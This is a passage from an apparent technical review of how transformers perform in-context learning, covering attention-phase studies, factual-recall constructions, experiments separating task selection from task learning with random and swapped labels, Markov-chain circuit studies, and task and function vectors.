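With nine classes, p is 4/8, or one half, and the accuracy is 75%. Minegishi and colleagues write the probability as 1 − C(K−2, 4)/C(K−1, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For nine classes this is 1 − 35/70, also one half. No method that uses only the query and the labels can do better, because when the rival is absent, the labels shown are equally likely under both tasks.

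The formula predicts accuracies of 79%, 63% and 56% for 8, 16 and 32 classes, respectively. Models restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern matched these predictions closely.

The same elimination works for "Alice → New York, Jack →". Jack's two possible answers are Boston and New York, and New York is already Alice's answer, so Jack's must be Boston. Elimination doesn't help with "Jack → Boston, Alice → New York, Bob →", because neither of Bob's possible answers appears in the prompt. It would also fail if two people could have the same birthplace.

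The 75% for nine classes matches the 75% plateau in the main experiment only by coincidence. In the main experiment, 64 classes shared 32 labels, so a label that appeared in a demonstration could still be right for the query. If the random assignment made some labels more common under one task than another, the labels would also have provided some evidence about the task, which may explain part of the gain.

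The answers of a model in phase 2 should not depend on which label goes with which item. When Minegishi and colleagues shuffled the labels among the demonstrations, accuracy on the shuffled prompts rose as the phase 2 pattern formed. They suggest that similar circuits in large models explain why random labels often do little harm to those models' performance.

The phases depend on the training data and the number of attention heads. With noisier items, which are harder to memorise, the model skipped phase 2, and at the highest noise level it also skipped phase 1. With 16 or more demonstrations per prompt, accuracy jumped straight to perfect. With several attention heads, accuracy rose smoothly, although individual heads' attention patterns still changed abruptly. In a two-head model, one head kept attending to the query while the other went through something like phase 2 and ended up using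 whole pairs. A smooth training curve in a large model therefore does not rule out sudden changes inside it.

Minegishi and colleagues also looked for these patterns in GPT2-XL, an ordinary pretrained model with 48 layers. They gave it two reviews labelled by sentiment and a third to classify. Labels attended most to their own reviews in the early layers, while the query attended more to the labels in the middle and later layers. This order matches phase 3, but the evidence is weak. The figures are averages over all the heads in a layer, and a label might attend to the text before it for many reasons unrelated to the task.

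### Looking up the relation that links a pair

The attention patterns show that the model brings each item and its label together, but not how "Jack" and "Boston" together point to "born in". Huang and colleagues construct this step explicitly. Their transformer has one attention head and an MLP that stores facts as triples, such as (Jack, born in, Boston). When the MLP receives the sum of the vectors for any two members of a triple, it gives the third member its highest score.

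Every word has a vector of length one at right angles to all the others. One neuron in the MLP responds to Jack and Boston. It adds up how much of each is in its input, squares the total, and adds the result to the score of every relation that links the two. With the input "Jack + Boston", the scores are:

- "born in" gets (1 + 1)² = 4 from the neuron for Jack and Boston.
- "works in" gets 1² from the neuron for Jack and New York and 1² from the neuron for Alice and Boston, a total of 2.

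Without the squaring, the two relations would tie at 2, because the input contains one matching person and one matching city for each. Squaring gives a person and a city more weight when the same fact links them.

Huang and colleagues call their task in-context factual recall. A prompt consists of two demonstrations, a query and an end marker. The model first predicts a token for the relation, such as "born in", then adds it to the prompt and predicts the answer token. For the second prediction, the attention head only has to retrieve "Bob", because the relation is already at the current position. The MLP receives "Bob + born in" and returns "Chicago".

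### Why equal attention is not enough

Finding the relation is harder, because the single attention layer blends the whole prompt into one vector before the MLP can look anything up. Let v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ be the attention weights on Jack, Boston, Alice and New York, and suppose that the query and the end marker get no attention. The true relation links Jack with Boston and Alice with New York. The swapped relation links Jack with New York and Alice with Boston. Their scores are

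true: (v₁ + v₂)² + (v₃ + v₄)²

swapped: (v₁ + v₄)² + (v₃ + v₂)²

and the true relation leads by 2(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄).

With equal weights of ¼, this lead is zero because the blended vector contains the same amount of each word and so doesn't show which city went with which person. If Jack and Boston each get ⅓ while Alice and New York each get ⅙, the true relation scores 0.556 and the swapped one 0.5. The weights now identify the pairs, because the two words with more weight belong together, as do the two with less.

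The imbalance must not go too far, because a model that attended only to Jack and Boston would lose the evidence from Alice. To see this, take a world with three people, three cities and all six one-to-one relations between them:

| Relation | Jack | Alice | Bob | Weights ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | Weights ⅓, ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ | Weights ½, ½, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Boston | New York | Chicago | 0.500 | 0.556 | 1.000 |
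| Swapped | New York | Boston | Chicago | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Fits Jack only | Boston | Chicago | New York | 0.375 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Fits Alice only | Chicago | New York | Boston | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| Fits neither (two relations) | – | – | – | 0.375 | 0.389 | 0.500 |

If all the weight is on the first pair, the true relation ties with one that fits only Jack. With weights of ⅓ and ⅙, the two next-best relations both score 0.5, and shifting weight in either direction would bring one of their scores closer to the true relation's.

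In this tiny world, the true and swapped relations both give Chicago for Bob, so confusing them would not change the final answer. In a larger world they can give different answers, as "born in" and "works in" do for Bob in the opening example.

Huang and colleagues prove that training reaches this kind of solution in the three-person case. During gradient descent, the model first learns to ignore the query and the end marker, and reaches equal weights of ¼. Training then stalls, with the probability split between the true and swapped relations, because nothing favours one demonstration over the other. A small random change to the weights breaks the tie, so which demonstration ends up with more weight is a matter of chance. Further training increases the imbalance between the pairs and evens out the weights within each pair.

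### Learning where to attend

This model must produce the relation before the answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the three-person case, its accuracy cannot exceed 1/3 if it has to answer without first producing the relation, which is no better than picking a city at random. The MLP's stored facts give one city a higher score than another only when its input contains both a person and a relation. Without the relation, all three cities tie, whatever the attention weights.

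This ceiling depends on the fixed MLP and the single layer. A deeper model could find the relation in one layer and use it in a later one, without stating it in the output. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) gives some evidence that pretrained models work in this order. By copying activations between prompts in four models of 28 to 36 layers, it found that the relation begins to determine the output 10 to 16 tested layers before the subject does. Information about the subject is available in early layers at the subject's position, but takes effect in late layers at the final position. However, the prompts in that study state the relation, so the results do not show how long a model takes to infer it from demonstrations.

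Huang and colleagues' main theorem shows that a model learning the two steps with n subjects reaches at least 99% accuracy after a number of training prompts that grows only as a power of log n. So few prompts are enough because the MLP already stores the facts, and only the attention weights on positions have to change. These weights do not depend on who the people are, so what the model learns from Jack and Alice applies to everyone.

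The theorem requires a low "temperature", the number by which the model divides its scores before turning them into probabilities. A lead of 0.056 would give the true relation odds of only about 1.06 to 1 over its rival at a temperature of 1, but about 260 to 1 at 0.01. In the general case, the proof gives one demonstration only slightly more attention than the others, which is enough because the temperature is low.

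In experiments with random relations, eight training prompts were often enough for the model to identify the relation with high accuracy. Once it identified the relation, it always gave the right answer. Equal attention within pairs and unequal attention between pairs also appeared with three demonstrations, and when Huang and colleagues pretrained the MLP on facts instead of building it by hand. The runs that show this pattern for two demonstrations used 64 relations among eight subjects. Two subjects can have only 56 different pairs of answers, so some prompts must fit more than one relation, and the model could not have been right every time.

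The training also includes the relation's name as a target, whereas ordinary text often leaves the name out. For example, a list of countries and their capitals might not contain the word "capital".

Few real prompts would require unequal attention. The theorem assumes that a fixed share of prompts have a swapped rival, and Huang and colleagues point out that equal attention to the four words is enough when none do. For example, "Brazil → Portuguese, Austria → German" fits "language" but not "demonym". No ordinary relation pairs Brazil with German and Austria with Portuguese, so a model could give all four words equal attention and still find more support for "language". When answers overlap, a model must check subjects and answers against stored facts, but it needs to track which answer went with which subject only when a swap is possible.

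Unequal weights may also be a workaround for having only one layer. The two-layer model of Minegishi and colleagues joins each pair before combining the pairs, so it doesn't need to mark them by weight. With ten demonstrations, the one-layer method would need ten different weights that add up to one, so the differences between them would be small.

### Facts in the MLP or in the subject's vector

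Huang and colleagues' MLP has three neurons for every possible pairing of a subject with an answer, so it becomes very large as the number of subjects grows. They note that there are more efficient versions that grow roughly in line with the number of facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that the subjects' vectors could store the facts instead, with the MLP only selecting among them.

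In their construction, each subject's vector has one block for every relation, containing a code for the answer. Kenya's vector would have a block for Nairobi and another for the shilling. The MLP passes on the block for the relation in the prompt. With N subjects and R relations, the length of the vectors and the width of the MLP need to grow only in proportion to R log N, even when all the relations share the same answers. The total number of parameters is similar to that of an MLP memory, because every subject needs a longer vector.

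Ravfogel and colleagues found this structure in one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, a model with trainable word vectors learned every fact at a vector length of 128. When the word vectors were frozen at their random starting values, the facts had to be stored elsewhere, and the model needed a length of 512. In the models with trainable word vectors, a linear readout could recover nearly every answer from the subject's vector alone.

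A further test checked whether the MLP acts as a selector or a store of facts. The researchers froze a trained model, invented new random facts and calculated new subject vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP gave many of the new answers correctly, which an MLP that had memorised the old facts could not have done.

The two kinds of memory also fail differently. When Ravfogel and colleagues made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the errors were answers that were true of the right subject under a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In a model of similar accuracy with fixed word vectors, the share was only 39%.

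A model that completes the capital prompt for Kenya with "shilling" may have selected the wrong relation, or it may have correctly inferred "capital" and then failed to isolate Nairobi among the facts about Kenya. Even models that were told the relation explicitly have confused one of the subject's attributes with another. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could state the relation in the prompt and see whether the error persists.

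Pretrained language models show some of the same structure. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a fact's answer from the internal vector at the end of the subject's name. They tested three models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia that the models could already recall. At the best layer, the probe's first choice matched the first token of the answer for 53–55% of the facts, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. The probes worked best about three quarters of the way through the network, so the model seems to add the facts to the subject's vector gradually. These results are correlational and do not show that the model selects its answer from that vector.

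Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, argue that the two accounts need not conflict in pretrained models. MLPs in the early and middle layers could look up facts and add them to the subject's vector, from which a relation would later select one. They built a readout to see what this vector contains before any relation is known, using the neutral prompt "{} is known for" with the subject's name in the brackets. They tested it on the open model OLMo-3-7B. For 24 countries, the readout's top five words included the capital 42% of the time and the largest city equally often. For 30 countries, they included the currency only 3% of the time.

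The readout's ranking of a relation's answers also predicted how well a linear formula could reproduce the model's answers for that relation, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. Capitals may therefore be easier to select than currencies partly because the country's name already makes them more likely answers before the demonstrations have any effect.

To infer a relation from demonstrations, a model must use its memory in the opposite direction, going from a subject and an answer to the relation between them. The MLP of Huang and colleagues can do this by design. If the facts are in the subject's vector, a model would instead have to compare Boston with each of Jack's stored attributes to find the match. Ravfogel and colleagues tested only prompts that state the relation, so it is unknown whether their models could learn this comparison as easily as they learned to select an answer.

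## Selecting a known task and learning a new one

A model that checks subjects and answers against stored facts can choose between "born in" and "works in" because its weights already hold both relations. But a prompt can also follow a mapping that the model has never stored. The Bayesian formula sets an exact limit on what selection can do with such a prompt. If r ranges over the tasks the model can already perform, then

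p(y | x, D) = Σᵣ p(y | x, r) · p(r | D) ≤ maxᵣ p(y | x, r)

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. If no known task gives the answer y to the query x with a probability above 0.1, no demonstrations can raise the probability of y above 0.1. A model that exceeds this limit has done more than select. It has worked out at least part of a new mapping from the demonstrations, which is task learning.

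### Four hard cases

A prompt can pair each country with the wrong capital, as in "Japan → Paris, France → Cairo, Kenya →". A model that can only select a known task should answer "Nairobi", because "capital" still explains the list better than any other relation. If the pairings are random, a model that can learn a new task has no better answer, since nothing in the prompt indicates which capital Kenya was given. Adding Kenya to the demonstrations would supply the answer, but the model could then copy it. Permuted capitals therefore test learning only if the permutation follows a rule, such as giving each country the capital of the next one in the alphabet.

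Classification avoids this problem because a few labels recur across all the inputs. If a prompt labels favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", the same swap applies to any new review. A model that can only select tasks it already knows would keep giving the true label, or guess between the two if the demonstrations made the labels look arbitrary. It could give the swapped label more than half the time only if "give the opposite sentiment" were already one of those tasks.

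If a prompt uses invented labels, such as "foo" for favourable reviews and "bar" for unfavourable ones, no known task connects a review to either word. A model that can only select known tasks could work out that the answer is "foo" or "bar", but it would be right only half the time.

The last case combines two known tasks, as in "Japan → TOKYO, France → PARIS, Kenya →". Answering "NAIROBI" counts as selection only if the list of known tasks includes combinations. One can test whether the model already knows this combination by asking it for Kenya's capital in upper case. This test does not work for invented labels, because the question would have to state the mapping.

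| Prompt | Selection of a single known task | Selection plus composition | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly permuted capitals | True capital | True capital | A guess among the unused capitals |
| Exchanged sentiment labels | True label, or a guess | Exchanged label | Exchanged label |
| "foo" and "bar" | A guess | Right, if the model can add a word substitution | Right |
| Capitals in upper case | "Nairobi" or "KENYA" | "NAIROBI" | "NAIROBI" |

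Composition and learning make similar predictions in most of these cases, so accuracy on unusual labels cannot tell them apart.

### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tried to separate what they call task recognition from task learning. In their definition, a model that only recognises a task uses the inputs and the labels in the demonstrations but not how they are paired:

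p(y | x, pairs) = p(y | x, inputs, labels)

This is narrower than selection. To choose between "language" and "demonym", a model has to use the pairing of inputs and outputs in the demonstrations, even if it has already learned both relations well. Tests with random labels can therefore underestimate how well a model selects a task.

"What In-Context Learning 'Learns' In-Context" compared three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. "Gold" prompts had correct labels, and "random" prompts had labels drawn at random from the task's label set. "Abstract" prompts replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and left out any wording that described the task. Because models tend to associate even "0" with "negative", the replacements were randomly reassigned to labels for every prompt. The experiments used GPT-3, OPT and LLaMA models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

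With random labels, accuracy was about the same for every model size and number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With abstract labels, adding demonstrations hardly helped small models but greatly improved large ones. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy on gold prompts, but the largest LLaMA did not. Abstract labels were harder to learn for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for judging sentiment.

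Pan and colleagues concluded that recognition is present at all scales and that learning emerges in large models. They also noted that a model might link the abstract labels back to concepts from its training, in which case the apparent learning could be an advanced form of recognition. A model that labels reviews "0" and "1" may already know how to sort them by sentiment, so only the names of the two groups are new.

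Yang and colleagues looked for the two abilities in separate attention heads and tested this division by changing the demonstrations. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts but kept the labels and left the query readable, disabling the heads that favour the correct label had little effect. These heads therefore seem to depend on the content of the demonstrations and not only on stored knowledge about the query.

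### Labels that contradict their meaning

Swapped labels are a harder test than invented ones because the demonstrations have to outweigh the meanings of the label words. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped a growing share of the labels in six binary classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the true labels, so when every label was swapped, a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score 0%.

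The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all labels were swapped, so 77.5% of its answers matched the swapped labels. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. GPT-3 models of up to 175 billion parameters fell only to about chance. They stopped relying on the labels' usual meanings but did not adopt the swapped ones. The largest of them had learned abstract labels well in Pan and colleagues' experiments, where the labels had no usual meaning to override.

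Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, had mixed effects. The accuracy of the tuned versions of PaLM never fell below chance on exchanged labels, so they were worse at following the exchange. But they were better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", and the 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points.

Newer models can follow exchanged labels at much smaller sizes. Gao and Gao tested four base models from the Qwen3 family on prompts with twelve demonstrations. They again measured the margin, here in favour of the label that the demonstrations imply. Each prompt appeared once with natural labels and once with the labels exchanged, which let them split the margin into two parts:

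natural margin = R + P, and exchanged margin = R − P

Here R is the part that follows the demonstrations and P is the part that follows the meanings of the words. The table gives average margins in nats:

| Model size | Invented labels | Natural labels | Exchanged labels | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.32 | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 0.87 | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4B | 1.62 | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
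| 8B | 2.43 | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts grow with size, but R grows faster. At 0.6 billion parameters the two cancel out, and at 8 billion the average margin favours the exchanged label by odds of nearly 3 to 1. Larger models therefore follow the exchange even though word meanings influence them more. Gao and Gao also found heads that reduce P, and their combined effect rose from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 4.0 in the largest. This correlation, across only four models from one family, does not establish that these heads cause the trend.

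In the instruction-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter model, R was 7.30 and P was 6.75. Tuning multiplied both by about 2.5 and left them nearly balanced, which may be why tuned models often score near chance on exchanged labels.

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and reached the more negative conclusion that models of this size cannot redefine labels from a few examples. The paper cites a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the exchanged one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model. With eight demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.5% on a sentiment dataset with natural labels and 47.4% with exchanged ones, so about half of its answers followed the exchange. On news topics, only 20.8%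 followed the permuted labels.

The prompts also told the model to classify each review by its sentiment, which contradicts the swapped labels. Accuracy was still falling as Krishna Kumar added demonstrations. On sentiment, it fell by 5 to 10 points with one demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, so the models may need more demonstrations to adopt the swapped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt swapped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

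*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored answers against the exchanged labels and found that all its models improved with demonstrations, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of these were state-space models, which do not use attention. The improvement suggests that even small models pick up part of the new mapping, though most of their answers may still not have followed the exchange.

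### Selection, a learning algorithm, or composition

Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, set out three hypotheses. Under task selection, the demonstrations pick out a task from pretraining. Under meta-learning, pretraining has taught the model a general learning algorithm, such as gradient descent, which it applies to the demonstrations. Under structured task selection, the demonstrations pick out a sequence of known tasks, and the combination may be new. For two tasks, with p for the input and r for the answer, the combination is

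ρ(r | p) = Σ_m ρ₁(r | m) · ρ₂(m | p)

where m is an intermediate answer. In the upper-case example, ρ₂ turns Kenya into "Nairobi" and ρ₁ turns that into "NAIROBI".

One test of plain selection replaced each label with an arbitrary word, using three text classification datasets and Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. If the models could only select a known task, they would perform at chance. The largest model started near chance with few demonstrations, but with more it rose above 80% on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights all classes equally. On two datasets it eventually matched its performance with normal labels. With 32 demonstrations, even the smallest model was well above chance.

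The test for meta-learning kept the labels and altered the inputs, including template words such as "Review". An algorithm that treats words as meaningless symbols should perform at least as well with altered inputs as with altered labels. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored about 50% when trained on word counts from the same examples, compared with 41% for guessing. Llama 2 70B scored at or below chance, even when the demonstrations filled its whole context.

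These results are evidence against a learning algorithm that works on bare symbols, but they do not rule out one that works on the model's internal features, because altering the words also destroys those features. Similarly, a person who could easily learn to call good reviews "foo" would struggle if the reviews were written in an unknown code.

In a further experiment, the reviews were removed and the model only had to map one label word to another, with every test pair already in the demonstrations. Linear regression trained by gradient descent got nearly everything right. Llama 2 70B scored above 90% on the datasets with few labels but only 59.8% on DBpedia, which has many more. This gap is hard to explain if the model was running linear regression, or even if it was copying reliably.

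Li and colleagues argue that the model first classifies the review and then replaces the label with the new word. Across 500 random substitutions, those the model learned better on their own also tended to work better as review labels, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. Familiar substitutions were easier than random ones. On DBpedia, the model scored 95.8% when it had to replace each label with a synonym and 84.5% when it had to use an antonym.

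Structured selection is consistent with these results, but the evidence for it is indirect. The correlations are modest, and a learning algorithm that favours familiar patterns would also learn synonyms more easily. The hypothesis is also very flexible. To explain how a model could learn an arbitrary substitution, Li and colleagues chain synonyms until "positive" becomes "tang" and "negative" becomes "or". If chaining can connect these pairs, it can connect almost any pair, and the hypothesis rules out little. Its clearest prediction is that longer chains should be harder, and Li and colleagues did find this.

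### When learning a label is retrieval

*Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a different explanation of how models use invented labels. A model can find an earlier review that resembles the query and copy its label. It could already have learned this procedure from similar tasks in training, and the procedure works with any label.

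They tested this by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on a two-step task. The model had to estimate a linear function from the examples and use it to sort each input into a class, then retrieve that class's label from an earlier example. The labels shifted from prompt to prompt, and the researchers varied the range of shifts in training. Only the model trained on the widest range, 100 to 2,000, could handle labels from shifts of 3,000 to 3,100. A wider range of labels no longer helped when they replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, because variety in the labels had taught the model to use new labels but not to sort inputs in a new way.

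They also gave Llama 2 7B a random linear rule that sorted word vectors into ten classes. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing, even with contexts of length 1,000. It did much better on a version that needed only retrieval. The linear rule was hard to learn because the word vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so even an ideal learner could not fully determine it from a thousand examples.

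Retrieval explains how the model can succeed with "foo" and "bar" without learning a new way to sort reviews. This explanation fits the label-retrieval circuit that Gao and Gao traced, which matches the query's class with the classes of earlier sentences. The mapping from reviews to "foo" still counts as new under the definition used here, so the model has learned it, but it has learned only which name goes with which class.

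Models trained on a single family of functions also apply that family to new problems. When Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on linear functions and tested it on quadratic ones, its error approached that of the best linear fit. A model trained on several families tends to use the one that fits the test examples with the least error. Yadlowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, describe this ability to select between families as narrow. Wang, Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that in-context learning works poorly when the mapping differs from those in training.

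### How many training tasks it takes

With a small model, an experimenter can list every training task and measure how the model performs on others. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) did this for linear regression. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers, and each example pairs an input x with y = w·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.25. The training set contains M such vectors, and a prompt contains up to 16 examples generated from one of them.

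There are two ideal predictors to compare with the model. One knows the M training tasks and selects among them. Its estimate is a weighted average of the training vectors, in which the weight of wᵢ is

weight of wᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

This is Bayes' rule with equal priors. The other predictor treats every vector as possible and uses ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line. If X holds the inputs as rows and y the outputs, its estimate is

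ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Suppose a one-dimensional training set contained only slopes of 1 and 3, and the examples in a prompt follow a slope of 2.5. As examples accumulate, the selecting predictor converges to 3, the nearest known slope. If the squared inputs add up to 16 and we ignore the noise, ridge regression gives 2.5 × 16/16.25, or about 2.46, and its estimate gets closer to 2.5 with more examples.

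With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the selecting predictor, close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of training tasks increased, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task made the model more like the selecting predictor below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but more like ridge regression above it, so that it performed well on vectors it had never seen.

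This is surprising because the selecting predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training data at any finite M. A model above the threshold does slightly worse in training than it could, but it can solve new tasks. It behaves as a Bayesian would under a prior over all vectors, not under the actual distribution of training tasks. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold, while more layers or longer internal vectors raised it.

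The tasks above the threshold are new in a limited sense, since they are still linear functions drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The model has learned to fit any function in this family, but that does not imply that it can fit functions from another family.

### Two circuits for the same prompt

Comparing predictions shows which strategy a model follows but not how the model carries it out. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), traces the circuits for both selection and learning in a two-layer transformer with one attention block and one MLP per layer. The model is trained on sequences from K Markov chains, each with ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. Each sequence comes from one chain and has no label identifying the chain.

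Gibson and colleagues build on work by Park and colleagues and distinguish four strategies. A model can either identify one of the K training chains or estimate the sequence's statistics from scratch. In either case, it can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs.

| | Single states | Neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the sequence | The first layer averages over all states, and its MLP turns the average into a prediction | The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them |
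| Identify a training chain | The first layer averages over all states, and the MLPs combine the average with the current state to recall a stored chain | The model encodes each pair, averages the codes, and uses the result to recall a stored chain |

The two circuits in the right-hand column correspond to task learning and task selection. The learning circuit is a statistical induction head. Like an ordinary induction head, it finds earlier occurrences of the current state, but it averages over what followed all of them. If state 4 has occurred five times before, followed three times by state 7 and twice by state 2, the circuit gives state 7 a probability of about 3/5 and state 2 about 2/5. This works for any chain, including one the model wasn't trained on.

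The selection circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, spreads its attention over the whole sequence instead of looking for matches. In symbols,

φₙ = (1/n) · Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

The first attention layer and its MLP encode each pair of neighbouring states as a vector, λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors into a task vector, φ. The second MLP, ψ, combines φ with the current state to produce the stored probabilities for the next state. The encoding λ has to be nonlinear. If it just added a vector for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state appeared, not on which state followed which. A single layer that attends equally to Jack, Alice, Boston and New York loses the pairing for the same reason.

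A recognition head can predict what follows state 4 even if 4 has not occurred earlier in the sequence, because the other pairs identify the chain and the weights store its transitions. An induction head would have no earlier 4 to match. The Kenya prompt has the same structure, because the model has to identify a relation from the demonstrations about Japan and France and apply it to a country that does not appear in them.

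Recognition also needs less evidence. Picking one of 64 equally likely chains takes 6 bits, whereas a full table for ten states has 90 independent probabilities to estimate. But the recognition circuit performs poorly on chains outside the training set.

Activation patching supports this account of the circuit. When Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence that followed chain B and inserted it into a run on chain A, the model predicted the next state according to chain B. The vector carried more information about which chain was in use as training progressed. Simple readouts from it recovered the posterior over the training chains better than they recovered the pair statistics, which is direct evidence that a small transformer represents a posterior internally.

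### Why training favours one circuit

The number of training chains determines which circuit forms. Every model first predicts from the frequencies of single states. With fewer than about 94 chains, it then learns to identify the chains, at first from single states and gradually from pairs. With more than about 94, it abruptly forms an induction head, which is a general solution. With up to an estimated 7,000 chains, further training eventually replaces the induction head with recognition of the training chains, because recognition gives a lower training loss.

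Gibson and colleagues explain the threshold at 94 chains as a race between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more. Whichever circuit first predicts well receives more of the later updates, which slows the other's development. At 94 chains, with different random starting points, some runs formed an induction head early and the rest never formed one.

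Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the updates to the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, with no change to the architecture. Giving the second MLP the chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, raised the threshold tenfold.

The upper limit of about 7,000 seems to come from storage capacity. In a simplified model of the recognition circuit, the limit rose steeply with the length of the task vector, and removing one hidden layer from the final MLP reduced it by a factor of ten. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long models took to start memorising. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains they memorised, gave about 5,000.

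A recognition head can also generalise to new chains if the task vector is long enough to hold all the pair statistics and there are enough training chains. The head then stores a description of the new task in the vector instead of pointing to an old one. Finding a task vector in a language model therefore does not establish that the model selected a known task.

In language models, the two abilities also seem to compete during pretraining. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured task recognition and task learning throughout pretraining and found that stronger competition between them was associated with worse in-context learning. By combining two small models with adaptive weights, they outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

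## How the selected task is represented inside the model

In the small transformer that Gibson and colleagues studied, replacing one internal vector was enough to make the model follow a different Markov chain. Pretrained language models contain similar vectors. A task vector is an internal activation that encodes a task and can make the model perform that task when a researcher inserts it while the model processes another prompt. A function vector is a task vector made by adding the outputs of a few attention heads. Two groups found these vectors independently in 2023. Hendel and colleagues copied the whole residual stream at one position from one prompt to another. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues traced the task to particular heads.

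### Moving a task between prompts

Hendel and colleagues needed a vector that depended on the demonstrations but not on the query. For capitals, their procedure goes like this:

1. Write the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, Peru →".
2. Run the model and save the residual stream at the last arrow after some middle layer L.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Kenya →", and replace the arrow's residual stream after layer L with the saved vector.
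4. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the answer.

The second prompt contains no demonstrations, so the inserted vector is the only source of information about the relation. The dummy query keeps information about Kenya out of that vector. Hendel and colleagues chose L by trying different layers on separate examples, and models of different sizes did best at a similar middle layer. These are their accuracies for country-to-capital:

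| Model | No demonstrations | Vector inserted | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The vector did less well in Pythia 12B, where its accuracy was 0.58, compared with 0.82 for the full prompt. On average across 18 tasks, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompts.

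### What a successful transplant shows

A successful transplant shows that one vector holds enough information for the model to do the task. The model might still work differently when the demonstrations are present, because later layers can attend to them directly. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector for another task with the same kind of input. In one pairing, the demonstrations matched each letter with the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from a prompt that matched letters with their upper-case forms. The model did the inserted task correctly 77% of the time, and 78% and 95% of the time in two other pairings. The vector can therefore override the demonstrations, at least in these simple tasks with one-token answers.

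High accuracy on capitals doesn't show whether the vector encodes "capital" or "largest city". Hendel and colleagues passed the vectors directly to the output layer to see which words scored highest. For LLaMA 13B, these words included "capital" and "administrative", which had not appeared in the prompt. For GPT-J, they included London, Paris and Tokyo, but also Chicago and Philadelphia, so its vector may encode something closer to "major city".

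### Building a vector from attention heads

By the middle layers, the residual stream at the last arrow contains much besides the task. Todd and colleagues isolated the task by finding the heads that carry it:

1. Collect prompts that the model completes correctly for each task, and average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Make uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations.
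3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of those heads.

In symbols, the function vector for task t is

v(t) = Σₐ ā(t), summed over the chosen heads a

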